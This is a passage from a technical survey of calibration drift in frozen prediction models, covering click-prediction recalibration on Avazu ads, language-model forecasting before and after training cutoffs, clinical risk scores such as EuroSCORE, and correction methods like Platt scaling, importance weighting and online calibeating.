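Yearly averages don't show day-to-day changes. Liu (2026) studied these in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, using 40.4 million mobile advertisements that the company Avazu recorded from 21 to 30 October 2014. Users clicked on 17.0% of them. Liu trained logistic regression and two neural networks for click prediction, DeepFM and DCN-v2, on data from 21 to 25 October and tested them on the next four days. Liu then moved the training window forward by one day and repeated the experiment. Every model had three training runs with different random seeds.

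For logistic regression, these are the average ECEs over the three seeds.

| Test day | Trained on 21–25 October | Trained on 22–26 October |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 26 | 0.0091 | |
| Monday 27 | 0.0116 | 0.0095 |
| Tuesday 28 | 0.0082 | 0.0099 |
| Wednesday 29 | 0.0057 | 0.0073 |
| Thursday 30 | | 0.0107 |

The error didn't grow steadily from either window. In the first column it was lowest on the last day, and in the second it was lowest on the third day and highest on the fourth. Chance can't explain these differences, because each test day has at least 2.6 million cases, which puts the noise floor of ECE below 0.001, and the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.0003.

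On Tuesday and Wednesday, moreover, the model with the more recent training data had the higher error. Whatever made a day difficult, it wasn't simply the time since training. (The two Monday figures aren't quite comparable. When a test day directly follows the training window, Liu leaves out its first six hours.)

The neural networks' results depended much more on the seed, with standard deviations of up to 0.0051, about half a typical ECE. From the first window, both networks had their highest error on Monday with one seed and on Wednesday with another. From the second window, their averages over the three seeds were nearly flat, at 0.0075 to 0.0084 for DeepFM and 0.0088 to 0.0093 for DCN-v2. Someone who trained each network only once could have mistaken an effect of the seed for a pattern over time.

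The direction of the error also changed. All three models trained on the first window predicted too few clicks on Sunday and Monday and too many on Wednesday. For logistic regression, the mean prediction minus the click rate was −0.0044, −0.0080, −0.0031 and +0.0031 on Sunday through Wednesday, respectively. When trained on the second window, logistic regression had a difference of only +0.0007 on Wednesday, but its ECE was still 0.007 because its predictions were too high for some ads and too low for others.

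Between Monday and Tuesday, the click rate fell from 18.2% to 15.2%, a large change for one day. Most of this drop did not harm calibration, because the mean prediction of the logistic regression from the first window also fell, from 17.4% to 14.9%. The model therefore predicted about five sixths of the drop from the ads' recorded features. Under label shift, its predictions would have fallen much less. The drop apparently came mainly from a change in the mix of ads and users, with only a small part left unexplained by the features.

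Log-loss would have been misleading here because it tends to fall when clicks become rarer, even if calibration does not improve. For the logistic regression from the second window, log-loss fell from 0.412 on Monday to 0.373 on Tuesday, while ECE rose slightly. An error of 0.01 on every prediction near 17% adds only 0.0004 nats, so a calibration change of the size Liu found is too small to notice in total log-loss.

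#### Random splits

Researchers usually evaluate click models on a random sample from the same days as the training data. Liu also did this, mixing all ten days together. For logistic regression, the ECE on the random split was 55 to 62% of the ECE on the first Sunday, depending on the seed. For the two networks, it ranged from 55% to 104%. The random split gave the lower ECE in 20 to 23 of the 24 combinations of model, window and test day.

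Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data, since the random split used 4.0 million ads and the first window 3.3 million. The second window used 3.9 million, and its AUC on the nearest day matched that of the random split, but the ECE of logistic regression was still half as large under the random split. A random split can therefore understate calibration error even when it doesn't overstate ranking performance.

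#### Recalibration on recent hours

Liu also recalibrated each model before each test day, using outcomes from the preceding six hours. This was done separately with isotonic regression and with Platt scaling, which fits an intercept and a slope to the log-odds. Three models, eight test days and two methods gave 48 adjustments per seed. Some reduced ECE a great deal, such as isotonic regression on the first Sunday, which lowered the ECE of logistic regression from 0.0092 to 0.0037. But 14 to 17 of the 48 adjustments per seed made ECE worse.

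In the worst case, the model's bias changed direction after the correction was fitted. On the evening of Tuesday 28 October, the logistic regression from the first window predicted 0.0071 too few clicks per ad, so Platt scaling raised its predictions. On Wednesday, the unadjusted model would have predicted 0.0031 too many, so raising its predictions made the error larger. An upward shift of 0.0071 would by itself increase Wednesday's bias from 0.0031 to 0.0102, and ECE rose from 0.0054 to 0.0112. The six hours of data from Tuesday evening contained a million ads, so a small sample can't explain the increase.

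Liu checked whether this arithmetic predicts harm in general. The rule was that an adjustment does harm if removing the recent bias would increase the day's bias. With the first seed, the rule was right in 42 of 48 cases, while always predicting no harm would have been right in 32. The rule did even better with the second seed, at 46 against 34, but hardly better than the baseline with the third, at 33 against 31. Nobody could have used the rule at the time, because it requires the coming day's bias.

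The number of hours made a large difference. The next table leaves out the test days that directly follow a training window, so that each row covers the same 36 adjustments.

| Data used for recalibration | Adjustments that made ECE worse, of 36 |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15–18 |
| 3 hours | 16–20 |
| 6 hours | 13–17 |
| 12 hours | 3–5 |
| 24 hours | 9–11 |
| 12 hours, thinned to the size of 1 hour | 4–7 |

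With the first seed, isotonic regression on 12 hours of data reduced the average ECE over these days from 0.0076 to 0.0043 for the first window and from 0.0090 to 0.0058 for the second.

The last row shows that the spread over time mattered much more than the number of ads. Liu kept only 5% of the ads from the 12 hours, about as many as in a single hour, and still got 88% of the full sample's advantage over the single hour. This is plausibly because each hour has its own bias. One hour with 93,000 ads has a sampling error of only 0.001, but if the hourly biases have a standard deviation of 0.01 around the day's average, that hour will typically be off by about 0.01. Averaging 12 hours with independent biases would reduce this error to 0.003.

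This doesn't explain why 24 hours of data did worse than 12. Six-hour windows that ended six hours before the test day did better than windows that ended right before it, even though their data was older and might have been less relevant. The earlier windows covered the afternoon, when there were also more ads, so Liu couldn't separate the effects of age, time of day and sample size.

Liu tried recalibrating only when the ECE over the preceding six hours exceeded a threshold chosen on the first window. On the second window, this rule did no better than always using isotonic regression and worse than always using Platt scaling. ECE over the recent hours was a poor predictor of the next day's ECE, with a correlation of about 0.39.

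In a simulated auction where each model bid in proportion to its predicted click probability, recalibration changed profit by only −0.21% to +0.26%. Small errors in a bid matter little in this kind of auction because they change the result only when a competing bid is very close.

#### What ten days can't show

The study covers one company's ads over ten days in 2014. The two training windows share four of their five days, and three test days appear in both columns, so the columns cover mostly the same period. The date, weekday and time since training all change from one test day to the next, and the data can't separate their effects.

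The results also don't rule out slow growth in calibration error over a longer period. The daily ECEs of logistic regression scatter by about 0.002, and with only four of them per window, a trend of 0.0005 a day would go unnoticed. Over a month, that trend would add 0.015, more than any value in the table of daily errors. The study does refute the assumption that time since training alone predicts calibration on a given day.

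### Language models after their training cutoff

A language model is frozen in the same sense, and its training data end at a known date, the cutoff. Comparing its forecasts for events before and after the cutoff may not isolate drift, because the training text may contain the answers to the earlier questions. Error can then rise at the cutoff even if the world hasn't changed, because models ordinarily do better on cases they were trained on than on new ones. The later questions may also be harder.

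Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* by giving models with different cutoffs the same set of roughly 470 questions from tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus. On questions from the last three months of 2024, GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose cutoff was around the end of the year, scored 0.136, although the researchers had told it to use only what was known before 2023. On questions past both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 scored 0.21 and DeepSeek 0.23, so DeepSeek wasn't the better forecaster in general.

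Human forecasters provide a second control. Their Brier score was 0.232 on questions from before all the cutoffs and 0.243 on questions from after them, while the models' score rose from 0.11 to 0.24. The later questions were slightly harder, but this can account for only about a tenth of the models' increase, and nearly all of it arose because their training data didn't contain the answers to the later questions.

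Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *FinCutBench*, found the same for financial facts, using multiple-choice questions dated by month. The accuracy of GPT-5.6-Sol fell by 46.8 percentage points across the period around its cutoff. On the same questions, older Qwen2.5 models, which couldn't have known the answers to either the earlier or the later ones, fell by only 3.3 points. These are accuracies, and calibration would survive such a fall if confidence fell equally far. (Stated cutoffs are approximate too. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.)

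Measurements of calibration itself show a smaller and less consistent change. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked models whether specific scientific results would be achieved by a given date. For three models, ECE on these yes/no questions rose after the cutoff, from 0.109 to 0.152, from 0.215 to 0.221, and from 0.401 to 0.448. On other types of question, it rose in some cases and fell in others.

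Remembered answers are a less likely explanation here. Accuracy on the yes/no questions was close to 50% both before and after the cutoff, so the models can't have known many of the earlier answers. Most of the miscalibration was present before the cutoff. The increase afterward might be drift, but without a control for difficulty, it might also reflect a different set of questions.

A high ECE on recent questions is not evidence of drift unless there is an earlier value to compare it with. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved after the models' cutoffs. Nel reported ECEs from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2.

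The highest of these figures is also doubtful because GPT-5.2 must often have answered no and then given its confidence in that answer, although Nel had asked for the probability of yes. It gave a number below 50% for only one question, yet 65% of its answers were right when only 40% of the correct answers were yes. Nel's calculation treats each number as the probability of yes, and the difference between the average of 0.80 and the yes rate of 0.40 accounts for the entire ECE. Compared with how often its answers were right, GPT-5.2 was overconfident by about 15 points.

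*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) does include an earlier value for comparison, and it shows the opposite change. The study gave six models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, half resolved by the end of 2024 and half from the end of June 2025 onwards. For Claude Opus, the calibration part of the Brier score fell from 0.023 on the earlier questions to 0.012 on the later ones. These values correspond to a typical gap between prediction and frequency of about 15 percentage points before the cutoff and 11 after it. The part of the score that rewards separating likely from unlikely events also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034, so the predictions became less informative.

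The two Qwen models in the study serve as a control because, in the paper, both sets of questions count as later than their October 2023 cutoff. Their total Brier scores improved by 0.030 and 0.021, and those of the four Claude models improved by 0.010 to 0.031. The similar improvement in the Qwen models, which crossed no cutoff, suggests that the later questions were easier, so the Claude models' better scores are weak evidence about the effect of crossing a cutoff. The comparison is also less clear for some Claude models. Sonnet 4.6, for example, has a January 2026 cutoff, so its training data may cover many of the "later" events.

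None of these comparisons tracks calibration as the time since the cutoff increases, which measuring drift would require. Li, Li and Cong came closest with a check that left out questions close to the cutoff, widening the excluded period from 0 to 360 days. Opus's Brier score on the remaining questions stayed between 0.180 and 0.195. Forecasts for more distant events were no worse overall, although the mix of questions changed with the distance from the cutoff.

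## Calibration drift in clinical risk models

Hospitals often use the same risk score for a decade or more, and they record which patients survive. Medicine therefore has unusually long records of how frozen models lose calibration. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, describe the usual practice, in which developers fit a score once and seldom revise it. EuroSCORE, which predicts the chance that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery, dates from 1999, and its successor appeared 13 years later. In the meantime patients get older, treatments improve and hospitals change how they measure the inputs. (Luijken's group, whose simulations came up earlier, also found miscalibration from changed measurements in nine real cases.)

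A risk score can be out of date on the day of publication. Jenkins and colleagues point out that if the outcome rate changes steadily while developers collect their data, the model will match the rate in the middle of that period. If mortality falls by 0.2 percentage points a year over five years of data collection, the average prediction will be 0.5 points too high by the end of the fifth year. If the decline continues, the error will grow further during analysis and publication.

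### Heart surgery in Britain

EuroSCORE is a logistic regression on age, sex, previous heart surgery and other risk factors. The table compares its average predicted mortality with actual mortality. The first two rows, from *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. The others, from *Cardiac surgery in older patients*, cover older patients in the UK.

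| Patients | Year | Observed mortality | Mean prediction | Predicted / observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 2001 | 4.1% | 5.6% | 1.4 |
| All adults | 2011 | 2.8% | 7.6% | 2.7 |
| Aged 70–79 | 2002 | 5.1% | 7.9% | 1.5 |
| Aged 70–79 | 2016 | 3.0% | 10.6% | 3.5 |
| Aged 80 or over | 2002 | 8.9% | 14.2% | 1.6 |
| Aged 80 or over | 2016 | 4.4% | 15.0% | 3.4 |

Predicted mortality was too high from the start, and it then rose while observed mortality fell. If observed mortality had risen in proportion to the predictions, it would have reached 5.6% for all adults by 2011, twice the actual rate. The gap between the average predicted and observed rates grew from 0.33 to 1.05 in log-odds.

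Among patients aged 80 or over, mortality halved while the average prediction hardly changed, so a change in the recorded risk factors probably doesn't explain the drop. Surgery may have become safer, or surgeons may have become better at turning away patients whose frailty the score doesn't measure. Either would lower the death rate at a given score, and these figures can't distinguish between them.

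The effects of individual risk factors also changed, along with the overall level of risk. *Dynamic clinical prediction models for cardiac surgery* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2013) used data on 316,713 operations at 37 hospitals and let the intercept and every weight change a little each month as new results came in. The intercept fell over the decade. A companion paper by the same group, *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery* (2013), reports that some risk factors, including poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber and surgery on the thoracic aorta, came to add less risk than in the fixed model. Subtracting the same constant from every patient's log-odds would therefore have left predictions for patients with those risk factors too high relative to the rest.

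Such errors matter for audits, in which health services compare a hospital's deaths with the number predicted. In 2011, a hospital with typical patients and a mortality of 5% would have looked safe because it was a third below its prediction of 7.6%, even though its death rate was almost twice the national rate.

### Kidney injury in veterans' hospitals

EuroSCORE is a single model, so its history can't show whether another method would have stayed calibrated longer. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) compared seven models that predict hospital-acquired kidney injury, built with methods including logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They trained all seven on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, then tracked the models' performance through 2012.

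Discrimination hardly changed, with an AUC of about 0.75, but every model increasingly overestimated the risk. The rate of kidney injury fell steadily from 7.7% to 6.2%. Under pure label shift, all log-odds should have fallen by 0.23, which turns a prediction of 10% into 8.1%. But patients were getting older, and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer. If the models treated these as signs of higher risk, their average prediction probably rose while the actual rate fell, as EuroSCORE's did.

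*Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) added seven models of death within 30 days of admission and examined what accompanied the drift. In all the models, overprediction grew as event rates fell. The kidney models began to differ from one another in calibration at about the time the relations between inputs and outcome changed. Random forests and neural networks drifted less than the regressions. Among the mortality models, changes in patient mix had less effect on the random forest, the neural network and a logistic regression with a squared penalty on its weights than on the others.

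The forest's advantage may come from its ability to learn interactions between risk factors. If diabetes is more dangerous in older patients, for example, a forest can learn this, whereas a regression without an interaction term averages the effect over all ages. The regression's errors for older diabetics then affect its overall calibration more as these patients become more common. This explanation fits the penalised regression less well, since a penalty doesn't add interactions. But the penalty keeps weights small, which may have limited the rise in predictions as patients accumulated risk factors.

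The methods rank differently in other studies. The review *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025) describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression had calibration slopes near 1 on later patients, while random forests and boosted trees had slopes of 0.88 to 0.93. Those forests and trees may have been overconfident from the first day and drifted little afterwards, so the result is compatible with Davis.

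The evidence for what caused the drift is weaker than the evidence that it occurred. Event rate, age, illness and medication all changed over the same nine years, so a model's error could correlate with any one of them even if that factor didn't cause it. The drift was also not uniform, and Davis and colleagues recommend updating models in response to periods of rapid drift instead of only on an annual or biannual schedule.

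### Intensive care in Silesia

In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) examined whether the relations between patient characteristics and death change over time. They divided 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in southern Poland between 2010 and 2020 into five equal-sized groups by date. For each of 48 characteristics, they tested whether the odds ratio (the odds of death with the characteristic divided by the odds without it) differed between periods. It differed for 22 characteristics, and cancer was the only one of these whose odds ratio moved in the same direction throughout.

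| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, cancer | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Odds ratio, high blood pressure | 0.85 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Odds ratio, cardiac arrest | 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.77 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| Odds ratio, infection | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 1.26 |
| Mortality, all patients | 44.2% | 42.7% | 44.4% | 45.3% | 40.5% |

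Cancer may have become less deadly in intensive care, but one unit at a cancer hospital also grew from 144 admissions in the first period to 455 in the last. After Liberski's group adjusted for differences between units, the change for cancer was no longer significant. Of the 22 characteristics, 11 still changed significantly after that adjustment. Only six of those 11 also changed significantly after a separate adjustment for the other recorded characteristics.

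The rise in high blood pressure appears to reflect a change in recording. Its frequency rose from 37.5% to 51.5% between the first two periods, whose midpoints are about 16 months apart, while diabetes rose from 18.6% to 25.7% and coronary disease from 34.7% to 46.7%. Patients can hardly have changed that quickly. The registry kept the same definitions throughout, but doctors may have begun to fill in the forms more thoroughly, and some units had stopped contributing. Liberski and colleagues suggest that the high blood pressure diagnosis initially marked a healthier, better-managed group and became less selective as it became more common, which is also consistent with more thorough recording.

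The group then fitted a model with 37 of the characteristics to the first period and tested it on the second, refitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on. AUC on the unseen periods was between 0.75 and 0.80, and the calibration slope was between 0.99 and 1.19. In the last period, the model predicted 44.4% mortality when the actual figure was 40.5%, and the calibration intercept was −0.20. Liberski and colleagues conclude that the level of risk drifted rather than the relative weights, so a new intercept would have been the main correction needed.

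That conclusion is reasonable for the average patient but less secure for particular groups. In a model with all 37 characteristics, the associations of 15 still changed significantly over time. These changes could partly cancel in the slope, so a model that underestimates the risk after cardiac arrest and overestimates it for other patients could have a slope near 1. The study also never tested an old model. Each version used all the data up to the start of its test period, so even the last test reached only about three years ahead.

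The size of the overprediction also depends on how the researchers counted some records. In the last period, 756 of 5,069 records have an outcome code whose meaning the researchers couldn't confirm. The other fields in these records suggest that the patients survived, so the researchers counted them as survivors, which seems right. Excluding these records would raise that period's mortality from 40.5% to 47.6%. The set of hospitals also changed, so the fall in mortality may reflect which units reported rather than better care.

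### Two German hospitals, three conditions

In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues trained separate models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at a community hospital and at a specialised heart and diabetes centre. They tested them on patients from 2018 to 2021 at the first hospital and 2019 to 2021 at the second. AUC was between 0.90 and 0.98 and didn't differ significantly between years, even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

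Calibration depended on the condition and the hospital. At the community hospital, the reliability curves for delirium and sepsis moved away from the diagonal at high predictions. At the heart centre, only the sepsis curve shifted, and only slightly. The kidney models stayed calibrated at both. ECE didn't clearly rise in any of the six cases. This may be because delirium and sepsis affected only a few per cent of patients, so few patients had high predictions.

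Cabanillas Silva's group checked whether the kidney models looked stable only because kidney injury is more common than delirium or sepsis. They reduced the number of cases and the incidence in the kidney data and still found no shift. They suspect the difference comes from how the outcomes were labeled. The kidney injury labels came from a fixed rule based on laboratory values, while the delirium and sepsis labels came from diagnostic codes assigned at discharge. If coding practice changes, the recorded outcome rate for the same patients changes too. The group didn't test this explanation.

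The alert rates at the community hospital show an error that did not appear in the AUC. Between 2018 and 2021, the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% to 17.2%, while the share with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. The researchers link the rise in alerts to longer patient records, which gave the models more observations. But records also grew longer at the heart centre, where alert rates stayed the same. Despite the extra alerts, an analysis that weighed correct alerts against false ones found no significant loss of clinical benefit.

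### Errors without a steady trend

EuroSCORE in Britain is the clearest case of an error that grew over many years. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (2026) reports that EuroSCORE II, the model's successor, has the opposite error at a Latin American surgical centre 2,600 metres above sea level.

| Year | Operations | Observed mortality | Mean prediction | Observed / predicted (95% interval) |
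|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 236 | 4.7% | 2.5% | 1.9 (1.0–3.4) |
| 2020 | 272 | 8.5% | 4.1% | 2.1 (1.4–3.1) |
| 2021 | 227 | 10.6% | 4.4% | 2.4 (1.6–3.6) |
| 2022 | 167 | 12.6% | 2.9% | 4.3 (2.8–6.6) |
| 2023 | 194 | 7.7% | 2.7% | 2.9 (1.7–4.8) |
| 2024 | 187 | 7.5% | 2.8% | 2.7 (1.6–4.6) |
| 2025 | 187 | 4.8% | 2.3% | 2.1 (1.1–4.1) |

The score was wrong by a factor of about 2.5 over the whole period, with no significant trend. Anyone who had ended the analysis in 2022 would have reported rapidly accelerating drift, but that year's peak may be partly due to chance. At a constant ratio of 2.5, about 12 patients would have died in 2022 instead of 21, and the chance of an equally unlikely excess in at least one of seven years is roughly 8%. The steady part of the error comes from a difference between this centre and the hospitals that supplied the original data, not from change at the centre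 over time.

Smaller studies are even harder to interpret. *Incremental Predictive Value of Post-Baseline Surgery and the Impact of Temporal Coding* (2026) fitted a model of death from infected heart valves to 155 patients from 2008 to 2017 and applied it to 123 later patients. The model predicted 27.3% mortality, and observed mortality was 34.7%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.4 to 18.8 points, so it includes both no drift and very large drift.

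*Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* (2026) reports no significant difference between 928 original patients and 152 later ones in the outcome rate or any of the model's six inputs. But the later predictions were too high on average and much too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.58 (95% interval 0.45 to 0.79). The small fall in the outcome rate, from 55% to 51%, can't explain these errors. The relation between the inputs and the outcome may have changed, or the model may have been overfitted from the start.

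### When acting on a prediction prevents the event

Doctors use risk scores to decide whom to treat, and successful treatment changes the outcomes that analysts later compare with the predictions. Suppose a model's predicted risks are exactly right under ordinary care. Staff now give extra treatment to every patient with a predicted risk of at least 20%, and this prevents half of the events in that group.

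| Prediction | Risk under ordinary care | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The low predictions are still right, but the high ones are now twice the observed frequency, which an analyst could easily mistake for overfitting. Under the definition of calibration, the model is miscalibrated, because c(x) now includes the effect of the treatment. But refitting it could do harm. If the refitted model predicts 12.5% for patients whose risk under ordinary care is 25%, those patients fall below the threshold and lose the treatment, and a quarter of them have the event.

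ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) describes a simulation with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. It found that models that predict death and kidney injury can impair their own later performance and that of other models. One model can affect another because the treatment it prompts can change the other's inputs and outcomes. The study protocol *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* predicts a similar effect for T-MACS, a diagnostic algorithm for emergency departments, because its use should change both the mix of patients and the relation between inputs and diagnosis. Neither source measures the size of the effect in practice.

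EuroSCORE may be a real example on a larger scale. In its own history of the score, the EuroSCORE project says that better measurement of surgical results cut risk-adjusted mortality by more than half, and that the improvement was greatest where monitoring was most robust. If so, the score helped to cause its own miscalibration. But hospitals that monitor their results closely may also be better run in other ways, and surgical technique was improving anyway.

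Calibration can drift even when predictions don't affect treatment. Davis's group and Liberski's group built their models retrospectively from patient records, so no doctor had acted on the predictions, and calibration still got worse. When a score is in daily use, however, a hospital can't tell from the records alone how many events the staff prevented. It could find out by hiding the predictions for a random sample of patients and comparing their outcomes with everybody else's, but that is hard to justify once doctors believe the score saves lives.

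## What recalibration experiments show about the cause

Recalibration changes the predicted probabilities but not the model, the cases or the outcomes, so a correction can serve as an experiment on the error. Adding one constant to all the log-odds removed most of the ECE on the 2016 loans, so most of that error was a constant shift. If log-loss stays high after a flexible correction fitted to plenty of current outcomes, either the outcomes are hard to predict or the predictions lack information that recalibration cannot restore. But a successful correction shows only the form of an error, not its cause, because errors with different causes can have the same form.

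### Platt scaling

Platt scaling corrects a model's predictions with the same intercept a and slope b that analysts use to describe its miscalibration:

L(g(x)) = a + b × L(f(x))

where g(x) is the corrected prediction. The analyst chooses the a and b that give the lowest log-loss on cases with known outcomes. A slope below 1 makes the predictions less extreme, and a negative slope reverses their order. With two classes, temperature scaling is the special case a = 0.

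Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, simulated three streams of 6,000 cases with different kinds of drift. For each stream they trained a logistic regression on the first 1,000 cases and then kept adjusting the Platt scaling parameters a and b as outcomes arrived.

In the label-shift stream, the outcome rate falls from 95% to 5%. It averaged 87.5% during training, so by the end the right correction is roughly a = −4.9 and b = 1. In the concept-shift stream, the input distribution stays fixed, but c(x) starts out alternating between 0.1 and 0.9 in bands of width 5 and moves towards 0.5, so the slope of the right correction falls to zero. The adjusted line followed the drift in both streams.

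In the covariate-shift stream, c(x) alternates between the same two values and never changes, while the centre of the inputs moves from 0 to 24. Gupta and Ramdas report these results:

| Cases | Accuracy, frozen | Accuracy, corrected | Error, frozen | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 (training) | 88% | | 0.10 | |
| 1,501–2,000 | 81% | 82% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 3,501–4,000 | 43% | 62% | 0.55 | 0.36 |
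| 5,501–6,000 | 24% | 88% | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The error in this table is the average of |prediction − c(x)|, not the ECE. The researchers could compute it because they had chosen c(x).

In the last window, the relation between input and outcome had stayed the same, but the frozen model extrapolated so badly that its predictions were nearly the opposite of the truth. Recalibrating with a negative slope therefore removed most of the error. An analyst who had only the predictions and outcomes would probably conclude, wrongly, that the relation had reversed.

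The correction reduced the error much less in the third window. The corrected model's error was 0.36, only slightly better than the 0.40 it would have had by always predicting 0.5, since c(x) is always 0.1 or 0.9. The model's curve did not line up with the true one there, and inputs with the same prediction could lie in bands with different true probabilities.

No correction that uses only the prediction can separate such cases. At best it replaces each prediction s with the observed frequency r(s), which makes the model calibrated but leaves the grouping loss. In an extreme example, Petej's two-class experiment with swapped labels, the reliability curve is flat at 0.5, so a perfect correction would predict 0.5 for every case. The ECE would be zero and the log-loss 0.69 nats, the same as for a coin toss.

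### Weighting source cases to resemble the target

Fitting a correction normally requires outcomes from the target. Under covariate shift, the analyst can use source outcomes instead, because for any correction g

average target loss = E_S[w(x) × loss(g(f(x)), y)]

where w(x) is the importance weight. Take again the two equally common groups that share the prediction 0.3 and have outcome rates of 0.1 and 0.5. If the second group's share rises to 75%, the weights are 0.5 and 1.5. The weighted frequency is (0.5 × 0.1 + 1.5 × 0.5)/2 = 0.40, which is the right correction, and it required no target outcomes. But if the second group had never occurred in the source, there would be no cases to give extra weight to, and the estimate would stay at 0.1. Every kind of input in the target must therefore also occur in the source, and often enough to learn from.

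Pampari and Ermon tested the method first with weights they knew exactly. They took two classes of photograph from CIFAR-10 and changed their ratio from 1:4 in the source to 4:1 in the target. The network's ECE on the target was 0.134. Temperature scaling on source outcomes reduced it only to 0.124, but with weights it reached 0.030, close to the 0.027 from using target outcomes. (They call this covariate shift, but they changed only the class frequencies, and their weights depend on the class, which is how one would correct for label shift. The two kinds of shift nearly coincide when a picture leaves little doubt about its class.)

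They then estimated the weights for Office-Home with a source-versus-target classifier, as one would have to in practice. Office-Home is a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, such as clip art and ordinary photographs. Each style served as the source for each of the others, which makes 12 pairs. Without recalibration, the average ECE on the target was 0.103.

| Outcomes used for the correction | Platt scaling | Temperature scaling |
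|---|---|---|
| Source, unweighted | 0.134 | 0.096 |
| Source, weighted | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| Target | 0.063 | 0.036 |

The bottom right value is the most informative about the cause. Temperature scaling fits a single number, and fitting it to target outcomes removed about two thirds of the error, so most of the error was general over- or underconfidence. Fitting it to source outcomes didn't give the right value, and weighting those outcomes didn't help on average. Weights did improve Platt scaling in 11 of the 12 pairs, with a tie in the other. With several classes, Platt scaling fits many parameters instead of one, which plausibly explains why it did so badly without weights. Because there were few target outcomes, it plausibly also explains why Platt scaling did worse than temperature scaling even when fitted to them.

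Errors in the weights can make the weighted correction worse than no correction, as Pampari and Ermon found when they added enough noise to the exact weights. Park and colleagues found that results depended heavily on the pair of datasets. For a network trained on USPS digits and tested on MNIST digits, weighting lowered the ECE after temperature scaling from 36.9% to 7.7%. For one trained on MNIST and tested on street numbers, weighting raised the ECE from 10.3% to 25.5%, with a standard deviation of 9 points between runs. They found that most MNIST images had weights close to zero in this case, so the correction depended on the few images that resembled street numbers.

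Park's group then trained the network to produce similar internal features for source and target, which forces them to overlap. With weights computed on those features, the ECE for street numbers was 8.6%. But removing the difference between source and target features can also remove a difference that affects the outcome. Two inputs with the same features may then have different true probabilities, which weighting can't correct.

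In digit experiments by Dong and colleagues, a small network tested on street numbers had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 61.9%. The error was 63.7% with TransCal, a later weighting method, and 1.0% after calibration with target labels. Even with the 1.0% error, the network could have read street numbers poorly, because ECE measures only how closely confidence matches accuracy.

### Updating the correction after every outcome

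If target outcomes arrive soon after the predictions, the analyst can keep adjusting a and b. Gupta and Ramdas treat this as a logistic regression that learns from one case at a time, with the model's log-odds as its only input. It starts with a = 0 and b = 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged. For each case, the method computes the corrected prediction p, waits for the outcome y, and calculates how the log-loss would change with a and b:

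gradient = (p − y, (p − y) × L(f(x)))

It then multiplies this gradient by ten times the inverse of a matrix and subtracts the result from (a, b). The matrix starts at 100 times the identity matrix, and the method adds to it the outer product of each new gradient with itself.

Suppose the first prediction is 0.80 and the outcome doesn't occur. The model's log-odds are 1.39, so the gradient is (0.80, 1.11). After the update, a = −0.08 and b = 0.89, and the next prediction of 0.80 becomes 0.76.

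Because the matrix only grows, later outcomes have less effect. For a prediction of 0.5, one outcome moves the intercept by 0.05 at the start but by about 0.004 after 5,000 such cases. This reduces noise in a stable stream, but it makes the correction slow to follow drift that begins late. Gupta and Ramdas suggest methods that prioritize recent data as a possible improvement.

They prove that the total log-loss can't greatly exceed that of the best fixed line, whatever the order of cases and outcomes. If the model's predictions lie between 0.01 and 0.99, the excess over T cases is at most

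2(e^B + 10B) ln T + 1

where B, at least 1, limits how large a and b may be in the fixed line. With B = 2, this is 468 nats for 5,000 cases, or 0.09 per case, which is more than the calibration loss in many of the examples so far. For a million cases it is only 0.0008 per case. But a fixed line may itself be poor when the population drifts. In the covariate-shift simulation, the right slope was close to 1 early in the stream and negative at the end, so no single line would have worked throughout. The guarantee therefore can't explain the good result in the last window.

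### Calibeating

Gupta and Ramdas add a step called calibeating, which uses the corrected predictions only to sort cases into bands, such as 0.7 to 0.8. In the tracking version, the final forecast is the observed frequency among all earlier cases in the same band. If 85% of the earlier cases between 0.7 and 0.8 had the outcome, the next forecast in that band is 0.85. This can correct a calibration curve that isn't a straight line in log-odds.

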